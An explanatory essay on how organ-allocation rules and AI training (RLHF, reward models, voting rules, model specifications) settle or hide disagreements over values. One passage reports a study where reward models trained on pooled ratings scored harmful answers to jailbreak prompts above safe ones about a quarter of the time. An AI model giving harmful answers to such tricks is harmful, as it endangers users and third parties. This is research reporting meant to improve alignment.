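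Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when each patient had several points in their favor. Twenty percent is high because even someone who flipped a coin could not score above 50 percent on this measure. Models for the least consistent people made errors 5 to 16 percentage points more often than models for the most consistent, and most of these models for the least consistent people got worse over time.

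When a committee averages the answers of hundreds of people, random changes partly cancel out, but changes in the same direction do not. Many of the more consistent participants gradually relied on fewer traits. They might have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they value, or they might have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

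Asking for reasons helps somewhat. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about their choices in allocating kidneys for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten used cutoffs or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't represent. For example, someone might care whether a patient has children but not how many. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Most thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 of the 20 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

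Better models could capture some of these rules, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to learn each person's own way of deciding. But a better model could not supply a firm preference where a person has none. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models' choices between kidney patients differ systematically from people's. It also tested a third answer, such as flipping a coin. Without that option, someone who can't decide has to pick a patient, and that choice counts as a preference in the data.

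## Settling the rule and reopening it: kidney allocation since 2009

Some participants at the St. Louis forum in January 2009 found LYFT too complicated and suggested matching kidneys to patients by age. The kidney committee published a plan in February 2011. According to Stanford HAI, it assigned a fifth of the kidneys by expected longevity and offered the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Under the age rule, a 65-year-old would have come ahead of a 66-year-old for a kidney from a 50-year-old donor, however long each had waited.

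Older patients had objected to LYFT because it would have given them fewer transplants. Age matching mostly avoided this. In the panel discussion *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), the scholar David Robinson explains that the plan would have kept everyone's chance of a transplant about the same but changed which kidney each person got, with older patients receiving older kidneys.

In August 2011 the committee heard that the plan would violate the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. It consulted legal experts and dropped age matching.

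### The top fifth

The committee published its next plan in September 2012, as OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*. It replaced LYFT with estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), which uses only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis and has never had a transplant, the formula reduces to:

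without diabetes: score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(dialysis years + 1)

with diabetes: score = 0.032 × (age − 25) + 0.216 × ln(dialysis years + 1) + 1.262

A higher score means a shorter expected life. After three years on dialysis, a 30-year-old with diabetes scores 1.72 and a 52-year-old without it scores 1.71, so the rule treats them as having about the same prospects. The rule no longer has a fixed age boundary, but each year of age after 25 still worsens a patient's score.

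The rule used this score only for the best kidneys, as measured by the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), on which lower is better.

| KDPI of the kidney | Order of priority, simplified |
|---|---|
| 20% or lower | hardest-to-match patients, past living donors, children, adults in the top fifth for expected survival, other adults |
| 21–34% | the same, without the preference for long expected survival |
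| 35–85% | hardest-to-match patients, past living donors, everyone else |
| above 85% | hardest-to-match adults, then other adults by waiting time across a wider area |

Within each group, patients got one point for every year of waiting, counted from the start of dialysis even if they joined the list later. They could also get up to 202 points, depending on how hard they were to match. This scale replaced a four-point bonus that had worked badly. In 2010, patients incompatible with 80 to 84 percent of donors got transplants at more than twice the rate of easy-to-match patients. Patients rated 100 percent incompatible got 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for the easiest to match.

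EPTS is simpler than LYFT partly because it considers only how long a patient would live after a transplant, not how many years the transplant would add. Suppose one patient would live 20 years with a transplant and 12 on dialysis, while another would live 14 years with a transplant and 3 on dialysis. LYFT favors the second patient, who would gain 11 years instead of 8. EPTS favors the first, who would live longer after the transplant. The committee called LYFT too complicated and unpredictable, but simplifying the score also changed the objective.

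The new score also made time on dialysis count both for and against a patient. A 40-year-old without diabetes who has had one year of dialysis scores 0.92. Five years later the same patient has five more points for waiting, but the score has risen to 1.55, which may put the patient outside the top fifth.

### What the compromise gave up

The committee projected that the rule would add 8,380 life-years a year, raising the total from 136,296 to 144,676. These totals include years recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway. In the same simulations, the average gain over staying on the waiting list was 5.01 years under the old rule and 5.27 under the new one. Multiplying each average by the number of recipients (11,531 and 11,365) shows that the total gain over staying on the waiting list rose by about 2,100 years.

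| Plan | Added years of life after transplant | Added years compared with staying on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 score | 10,268 | 3,402 |
| 2012 proposal | 8,380 | about 2,100 |

The simulations used data from different years, but a rough comparison suggests that the 2012 rule kept around three-fifths of the 2008 score's net benefit while using predicted survival to allocate only a fifth of the kidneys. Ranking purely by life-years would have gained about 34,000 life-years but disadvantaged older patients.

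The longevity preference probably produced most of the projected gain. When the committee simulated only the changes to waiting time, blood type and a few administrative rules, total life-years fell slightly. The gain appeared in the next run, which added the longevity preference for the top fifth, but also wider sharing and more priority for hard-to-match patients.

The committee also tested a plan that sorted patients and kidneys into five bands each and matched each band of patients to the corresponding band of kidneys. It rejected the plan because patients in some bands would have waited much longer than patients in others.

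### Why this version passed

The network's board adopted the proposal in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. Robinson gives much of the credit to the process. In his Russell Sage Foundation interview, he describes four practices that experts recommend for governing software: public participation, transparency, forecasts of a rule's effects, and audits by someone other than its operator. The kidney redesign used all four. For example, at the Dallas forum in 2007, the independent registry that analyzes transplant data showed charts of who would gain and lose under LYFT. The share of kidneys going to people in their 20s would have risen from 7 to 23 percent, while the share going to people in their 50s would have fallen by about half.

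Forecasts like these let patients object before a rule could affect them. Clive Grawe, who had polycystic kidney disease, was 54 and close to needing dialysis when he spoke against the plan in Dallas. Robinson had thought of public input as officials collecting opinions people already held, but he came to think that people formed and changed their opinions by taking part.

This better explains why LYFT failed than why the 2012 rule passed. The committee had also published LYFT and age matching, simulated their effects and asked for comments, but it dropped both.

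Robinson says the network rejected LYFT as unfair, partly because of objections like Grawe's. The 2012 proposal instead mostly cites the work LYFT would have created for hospitals. It reports that transplant programs worried about keeping patients' medical tests up to date if priorities changed with every kidney. Patients may have raised the moral objection, but four of the seven organizations named as represented in St. Louis were professional societies, and most of the committee members thanked in the proposal were physicians.

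The threat of a legal challenge ended age matching, and Robinson does not claim otherwise. Exhaustion may have made people more willing to settle, since by 2012 the work had taken nine years and more than 50 simulation runs, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The rule's content may matter more than any of this. The LYFT plans counted life-years for most kidneys, while the 2012 rule did not use expected survival for four-fifths of them, so its opponents had much less to lose. The 2012 rule also came in a package with changes that had their own supporters. Three regions had already tried counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, and nine had tried giving certain type A kidneys to patients with type B blood. The committee expected the package to increase transplants for Black, Hispanic and hard-to-match patients.

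Robinson admires the result but doesn't call it ideal. He describes democratic success as "a hot mess" that produces a compromise people can tolerate until they improve it.

### Ways to settle without agreeing

The adopted rule limited the preference based on expected survival to a fifth of the kidneys. People who disagree about how much survival should count can still accept such a limit, because each side can see the most it stands to lose. But the limit was open to further dispute. The committee wrote that it could extend the preference to more kidneys if it worked well, so anyone who opposed the preference on principle had reason to worry that it would expand.

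A cap can also be based on a factual mistake. In 2008 the committee limited LYFT's weight partly because living donation to children had fallen after children got priority for good kidneys. By 2012 it had found that living donation to other patients also fell over the same period, perhaps partly because of highly publicized donor deaths.

For the best kidneys, the rule gave priority to adults in the top fifth for expected survival, then ranked adults by points within each group. A threshold suits a prediction that is only moderately accurate. Given two recipients, EPTS correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using every available factor would raise this only to about 71 percent. If the committee had ranked all patients by EPTS, many would have moved up or down because of differences the score can't reliably detect.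 With a threshold, such errors matter mainly near the boundary, where two patients with almost the same prospects can get very different priority.

The law ruled out age bands, regardless of what they would have gained. Such a constraint protects people without anyone having to decide how many life-years their protection is worth. The ban satisfied people who objected to a fixed age boundary, but not those who thought age should not count at all, because the committee could comply and still use age as the main factor in a survival estimate.

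Under an exception for urgent cases, a doctor could transplant a local patient out of turn if the area's other kidney programs agreed and the doctor kept a record of their agreement. Such an exception is sensible when urgent cases are rare and hard to define in advance, since a formula would have to cover situations nobody has thought of. However, the patients who lose their turn have no part in the decision, and doctors can come to use the exception more often if nobody tracks its use.

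The federal regulation had relied on vague wording from the start. The committee could defend LYFT, age matching and the top-fifth rule as ways to pursue the "best use" of organs, so it could replace one with another without asking officials to rewrite the regulation. Vague wording helps when people agree on a broad aim and need time to work out a rule. It becomes a problem if nobody ever writes a precise rule, because the people who apply the vague one then decide what it means.

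### Returning lost waiting time

Robinson says the 2014 rule did not greatly change people's chances of a transplant by age. Transplant rates for different racial groups on the waiting list moved closer together. He attributes this to counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients whose doctors had referred them late, including many Black patients.

The timing fits, but the committee had warned that changes in donors and medical practice make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Rates among listed patients also leave out people who never get onto the list. Regulators grade hospitals on transplant outcomes, which discourages hospitals from listing patients they consider risky. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world".

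Race also affected waiting time, and the 2014 rule did not change this. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time once their kidney function falls to 20 milliliters a minute or less. Laboratories usually estimate this figure from creatinine in the blood. SRTR (2024), the registry that analyzes transplant data, explains that the formulas had included an adjustment that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. If the adjustment raised the estimate by 16 percent, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 19 would get 22, and would have to wait for their kidneys to get worse before accumulating any time.

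The committee had kept patients' race out of LYFT, and EPTS did not use it either. Race still affected the ranking through a laboratory estimate that determined when some patients' waiting time began.

The network banned these formulas in July 2022. In December its board voted unanimously to restore the lost waiting time, and the policy took effect on January 5, 2023, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Hospitals had to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moved the patient's start date back to the date of that test. One patient told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

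By June 2025 the network had restored waiting time to 21,119 candidates, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total (HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*). The same study found that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that the increase appeared among patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and among those who joined afterward. The researchers want to study longer-term outcomes before concluding that the gain will last.

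The need for old test results limited who could benefit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 had waiting time restored, and 104 lacked the required laboratory records. Some of the others had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Someone who saw no kidney specialist before starting dialysis may have no earlier test to submit, so the remedy can miss people who had the least access to care.

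The correction did not change the objective, so people who disagreed about how much waiting should count could still agree that the network had measured it wrongly. That may be why the vote was unanimous. But the number of kidneys did not change, so candidates who regained time moved ahead of others. The dispute over past harm also continued. In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether to allow a class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing and a Los Angeles hospital (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026)).

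### Kidneys that skipped the line

The ranking has an effect only if the regional organ procurement organizations follow it. They recover donated organs and are supposed to offer them to patients in the order the network's computer produces. In 2024 they skipped patients on the list in 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In June 2025 the share was 15.2 percent across all the organs the government tracked.

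Defenders of skipping patients usually argue that it saves organs. A low-quality kidney deteriorates while many hospitals refuse it in turn, so the procurement organization may go straight to a hospital that is likely to accept it. In its reply to the government, the OPTN blamed a system with "competing factors" and pressure from Medicare officials to recover more organs from medically complex donors. It cited a study in which organizations that skipped patients more often also handled more low-quality kidneys.

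That pattern is consistent with an effort to avoid waste, but it doesn't show that skipping patients reduced waste. In May 2025 the patient group DPC (2025) asked the government to find out whether fewer organs were going unused. The answer would settle part of the dispute, but people would still have to decide how many saved kidneys would justify passing over patients who were next in line.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, first treated the practice as a failure to follow the rules. In a February 21, 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) cited "potentially widespread non-compliance" and ordered the network to produce a plan to correct it. The agency noted that the network's policies did not define an "offer". Procurement staff sometimes made offers by phone or text message, where the network could not track them. The lack of a definition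 made it harder to tell when someone had broken the rule, though there is no sign that anyone left the word undefined on purpose.

The letter also narrowed an exception. Federal rules let a transplant hospital give an organ to another patient if the intended recipient can't use it and it would otherwise go to waste. The agency said that procurement organizations could not use this exception to make offers out of order, and that hospitals had to justify each case rather than rely on a general wish to avoid waste.

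The network's ethics committee had written an analysis of the practice in terms of utility, autonomy and equity. The network held it back from public comment in January 2025 because the federal order was imminent, then proposed releasing it as part of its response to the order.

In July 2025 the agency paused all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the network should fix known problems with existing rules before writing new ones. A good argument for this order is that simulations of a new ranking mean little if staff don't follow it. But the pause also delayed changes that might have made the ranking easier to follow. By January 2026 a working group had drafted a definition of an offer, a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys and measures to improve compliance, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

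### New lung weights before public comment

Lungs had already received a continuous score in 2023. In October 2025 the agency reported that out-of-sequence lung allocations had risen after that change. On November 20 the network's board voted to give more weight to placement efficiency, which depends on the distance between the donor and the transplant hospital. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the details.

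| Part of the lung score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being hard to match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Childhood and past donation | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The change raised the weight of placement efficiency relative to each of the other parts by almost 60 percent. Suppose two patients are otherwise equal, but the nearby one is ahead by 0.8 on the 0-to-1 efficiency scale, which is based on distance, and the distant one is ahead by 0.4 on the scale for waiting-list survival. Under the old weights, the distant patient gained 10 points for survival and lost 8 for efficiency, and so ranked first. Under the new weights, the distant patient gains about 9.4 and loses 12, so the nearby patient ranks first. The board also replaced the efficiency scale, so the effect on real patients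 depends on where they fall on the new one.

The agency expects the change to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and improve compliance, but says it will not eliminate out-of-sequence allocation. In a comment to HRSA supporting the change, the physician Thomas Kaleekal argued that skipping patients is unfair to everyone on the list, even if it happens less often with lungs than with some other organs.

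The network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. In a letter backed by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the board had overridden its own experts and when the public could comment. The foundation said that modeling the committee discussed had predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among hard-to-match patients. It also argued that out-of-sequence lung allocation had largely resolved itself.

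The evidence that the continuous score caused the problem seems weak, because procurement organizations had also been skipping kidney patients much more often, and kidneys had no continuous score. Something common to kidneys and lungs, such as more complex donors, could explain at least part of the increase in skipping. The board could still reasonably decide that shorter travel was worth giving up some medical priority, but that would be a decision about how much weight to give each, and the lung committee and many patients disagreed with it.

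The board put the new weights into effect by emergency action in May 2026. According to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026), public comment on the wider proposal remained open until July 3, so people were commenting on a score the network was already using. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected, arguing that a major change needs strong evidence both that a problem exists and that the remedy works. The society warned that the new weights could reduce access for patients with type O blood and for those whose immune systems reject most donors.

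## How AI training can hide value disagreement

The lung committee could object to the new weights because the transplant network had published them. AI developers also decide how much each consideration counts, but they do much of this through training, without having to write those weights down.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. To shape its behavior, developers then collect preference data, which are people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe its usual steps in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

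The developer settles one value question by choosing the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so their ratings train the chatbot to mention it less. If 80 percent of users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 20 points, mentioning it adds 3.2 points per user on average but loses 80 percent of the comparisons. Like Boston's ranked lists, a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

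The wording of the instructions can also hide disagreement. If a developer asks raters to choose the more "helpful" answer, one may look for information, another for emotional support and another for something to act on.

Developers can also train a model on a specification, a written statement of how it should behave. Often another AI model grades answers against the document, and the grades guide training much as human ratings do. If two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, which one prevails depends on how the grader interprets the document. The developer decides whose interests the document serves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

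### How a majority can lose

How to combine the ratings is another value question, and a developer can settle it without noticing. Suppose 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B wins under the Borda count, the voting rule that WeBuildAI used for food donations. The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last, so A averages 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 points per rater and B averages 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45.

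Fitting a reward model to these raters' comparisons gives the same winner, B. The standard method uses the formula that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients. It predicts an answer's chance of beating another by dividing its score by the sum of the two scores. (Reward models usually work with the logarithm of this score, which leaves the order unchanged.) The best fit gives A a score of about 2.7, B about 4.6 and C 1.

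| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three percentages, but the best fit matches each answer's total. A's percentages add up to 110 in both columns, and B's add up to 145 (45 + 100 in the data, 63 + 82 in the prediction). These totals are the Borda points multiplied by 100, so a developer who trains the model toward the highest score gets a model that answers B.

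In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the fitted scores always rank answers in the order of their Borda counts. The result requires a fixed set of answers, unlimited comparisons, and an equal chance of comparing every pair. The reward model must also be free to give any answer any score, and the fitting must penalize large scores. Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014, but they didn't consider raters who differ in ways the data don't record.

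Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, and the differences can change which answer wins. In the example, A wins if raters see A and B together more than 4.5 times as often as either of the other pairs. A also wins if nobody generates answer C, so whoever decides which answers to show can affect the result.

B may still be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 percent of raters put A last. Someone who believes in majority rule would choose A, which beats each of the others head to head, but B would suit someone who cares about broad acceptance. Under the Borda count, A would need the support of more than two-thirds of the raters to win. A developer could defend that threshold, but few people who fit a reward model know they have chosen one.

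*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, extends the point to other training methods. It concludes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. It also cites Dai and Fleisig, who noted that the comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

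Raters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 percent falsely ranked the answers A, C, B, A would win with its 1.10 points unchanged, while C would get 1.00 and B would fall to 0.90. Paid raters probably have little reason to do this, but people whose feedback shapes a product they rely on might, as Boston's parents did with their school lists.

### Two standards in one score

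Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the variation in raters' judgments is independent and follows the same pattern for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters. The method can therefore work despite ordinary carelessness. But when groups of people want different things, comparisons alone can't always reveal that ranking, however many the developer collects.

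They tested such a case on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had compared pairs of answers, judging half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

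| Reward model | Ratings used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score per answer | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score per answer | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious ranking | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With pooled ratings, the harmful answer won a quarter of the time. Nobody had chosen that rate, which came from mixing two standards without giving the reward model a label for which one applied to each comparison.

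The last row shows the researchers' partial remedy. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which widens where the ratings conflict. They ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range. This roughly halved the rate at which harmful answers won and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot on them.

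Under the cautious ranking, failing any one standard is nearly enough to rule an answer out. This makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but less sense for a political essay that a small group of raters hates. A developer who adopts this ranking is still choosing how to settle disagreement, but the choice is now visible.

### Error, ambiguity or values

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement between raters, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. But not all of the rest are value disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) identified the causes by examining 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each dataset. Some raters preferred a different format, and others disagreed about whether the model should have refused,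 or about which of two refusals was better.

Disputes over format are usually about taste, while disputes over safety refusals are more likely to be about how much risk to accept in order to be useful. The people who sorted the disputes by cause themselves agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6 on both datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

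Much of this disagreement disappears before training starts. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that other major public datasets either use a single rater for each example or merge several ratings into one label.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) offers a way to separate lasting disagreement from noise by asking some raters the same question twice:

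lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two raters differ − how often one rater gives two different answers)

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. If half always choose one answer and half always choose the other, two random raters differ 50 percent of the time and nobody contradicts themselves when asked again, so the result is 1. If everyone answers at random, raters differ from each other and contradict themselves 50 percent of the time, so the result is 0. The pooled data look the same in both cases, so a developer who asks each person only once can't tell them apart.

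Boerstler and colleagues' participants split almost evenly over one pair of kidney patients, and people gave their usual answer for that pair 86 percent of the time. At that rate, two answers from the same person would differ about 24 percent of the time, and answers from two different people about 50 percent of the time. So about half of the disagreement between people was lasting, and the rest came from individuals' inconsistency.

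Even lasting disagreement among raters can come from unclear instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test. The developer would then need to ask raters how they understood the question, and perhaps rewrite it.

Some researchers doubt that every rating expresses a preference. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often answer almost at random, which suggests that many have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

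Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain the whole 18.6 percent. However, the researchers found that the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error. But some inconsistent raters may be unsure for good reasons, and dropping them leaves the verdict to people who find the question easy.

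### Training that keeps viewpoints apart

Some recent methods are meant to keep disagreement in the model instead of averaging it away. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability for each possible level of quality. The model can represent cases where raters agree that one answer is better but disagree about whether the other is "normal" or "bad". This disagreement is milder than the one over A and B, where people want opposite answers.

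Other methods, surveyed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), model people or groups separately. A chatbot could then give A to the 55 percent and B to the 45 percent, so that everyone got their first choice. This works well for tone, length or format, where the answer affects only the reader. It can't settle whether a chatbot should help one person investigate another, because the two may want opposite things and only one of them is using the chatbot.

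When everyone has to share the same answer, the developer still needs a rule for combining the groups. One approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model for whichever group it serves worst. If Borda points measure how well an answer serves each group, A gets 0 from the smaller group and B gets at least 1 from both, so this approach chooses B. It would still choose B if the smaller group were only 5 percent of raters, whereas the Borda count would then choose A. A developer who wants to protect minorities may prefer B, but has to decide which groups count and how small a group can be before it loses this protection.

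*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training designed for diverse preferences can select one answer where several were acceptable. The data may be varied enough, as in PRISM, which collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, but that variety is lost if the last step reduces the preferences to a single target.

### When written principles collide

A specification should make value choices easier to see, since anyone can read it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well such documents settle conflicts between values. They sampled 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. AI models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's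 board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how far each answer favored each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of over 300,000 requests.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they called the only detailed one publicly available. Three AI judges from different companies read the whole specification and voted on whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer fails if the majority considered it noncompliant or ambiguous.

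| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which these models disagreed most |
|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In the second group, all five models failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with the least. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions in the cases they read. For example, the document told models to assume good intentions and also to avoid harm. A model that received a risky request with a plausible research purpose would break one principle by answering and the other by refusing.

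The judges also interpreted the document differently. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false. Another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. People would disagree about this case too, partly over how much say parents should have in what their children learn. If a developer uses one of these judges to grade answers in training, that judge's interpretation becomes part of the model's behavior without anyone having decided the question.

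The researchers wrote the requests to force conflicts, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The rates also don't separate failures caused by the specification from those caused by the models or the judges. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, though judges from OpenAI and Google also voted. Both the specification and the models have changed since.

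### Five values without weights

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its specification around five values: be faithful to human intent, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

OpenAI's Model Spec still sets which instructions take priority when they conflict. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares it with the August version and lists five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override the top level, which includes a ban on helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also added a rule to that level that the model must cooperate when authorized people want to monitor, correct or stop it. OpenAI sets the second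 level, developers can change the third, users can explicitly change the fourth, and context alone can override the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The five values have no weights. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but that mainly establishes whose wishes the model should start from, not how much harm it takes to outweigh them. Mowshowitz observes that few people would disagree with the five values and that the values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

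One example shows how OpenAI wants the model to handle a conflict. A user who asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order right away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait before deciding.

This works well when both wishes belong to one person who is there to answer. It doesn't help when two people want different things and only one of them is in the conversation. OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from the top level to the user level. The rule calls for explicit permission before the model imposes unusual burdens on other people, but users can explicitly override rules at that level. The firm limits on harm still apply, and Mowshowitz reports an AI model's view that the move changes little in practice, but the people who would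 bear those burdens have no say in the conversation.

In the reorganization, OpenAI also decided what counts as a value. It dropped sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of retiring its guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style, and would have given both principles more authority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company has invited people to say where they disagree with its balance.

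Like the federal organ regulation, the list gives broad aims without setting the rates at which one should be traded for another. The kidney committee had to publish its rates, but a language model's rates come from training, and people can only infer them from its answers, as Stewart and colleagues inferred those in the old lung rule. Zhang and colleagues did this for the models they tested. When the specifications gave unclear guidance, answers from Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, those from Google's Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and those from OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favored efficiency.

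## Finding and settling disagreement before training

A development team can look for value disagreements before it trains a model, while the rules are still easy to change. The institutional cases suggest ten steps. To illustrate them, suppose a chatbot user who seems to be about 15 asks for a plan to eat 600 calories a day for three weeks, far less than a teenager needs. All the figures for this example are invented.

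### Writing a rule that people can object to

The team should start by drafting a concrete rule. "Be helpful and keep teenagers safe" is as vague as the kidney network's "best use" of organs, which hid a disagreement over age until a committee proposed LYFT. A usable draft might require the model to withhold calorie targets and fasting schedules from users who are probably under 18, and instead explain the risk, offer a safer way to eat, and suggest talking to a parent or doctor. If a pediatrician, a parent and a 16-year-old all approve the draft immediately, it is probably still too vague.

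OpenAI observes in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. The company published ready-made policies for detecting risky content, including one on harmful body ideals.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles the company had already written for users aged 13 to 17. The principles put safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", and the company's safeguards include telling the model to take extra care with disordered eating. But putting safety first doesn't settle whether refusing a teenager's request for a diet plan is the safe choice when the teenager can find one on a forum.

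The team should then list who gains and who loses, and treat a list with no losers as incomplete. Charts of transplants by age let older patients object to LYFT before it could affect them. Under the draft diet rule, a teenager with an eating disorder is less likely to get a plan that worsens the disorder. But a teenager whose doctor has prescribed a strict diet gets less help, as does an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager. A wrestler trying to make a weight class may go to a website with no warnings.

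A team next has to decide which facts about a user the model may consider. The kidney committee kept race out of its survival scores, but race still affected some patients' waiting time through a laboratory formula. The diet rule depends on age, which the system may have to guess. OpenAI plans to treat users as under 18 when it isn't confident of their age, and to let adults verify theirs. Wrong guesses then mostly burden adults. That is a reasonable choice, but a team should make it deliberately.

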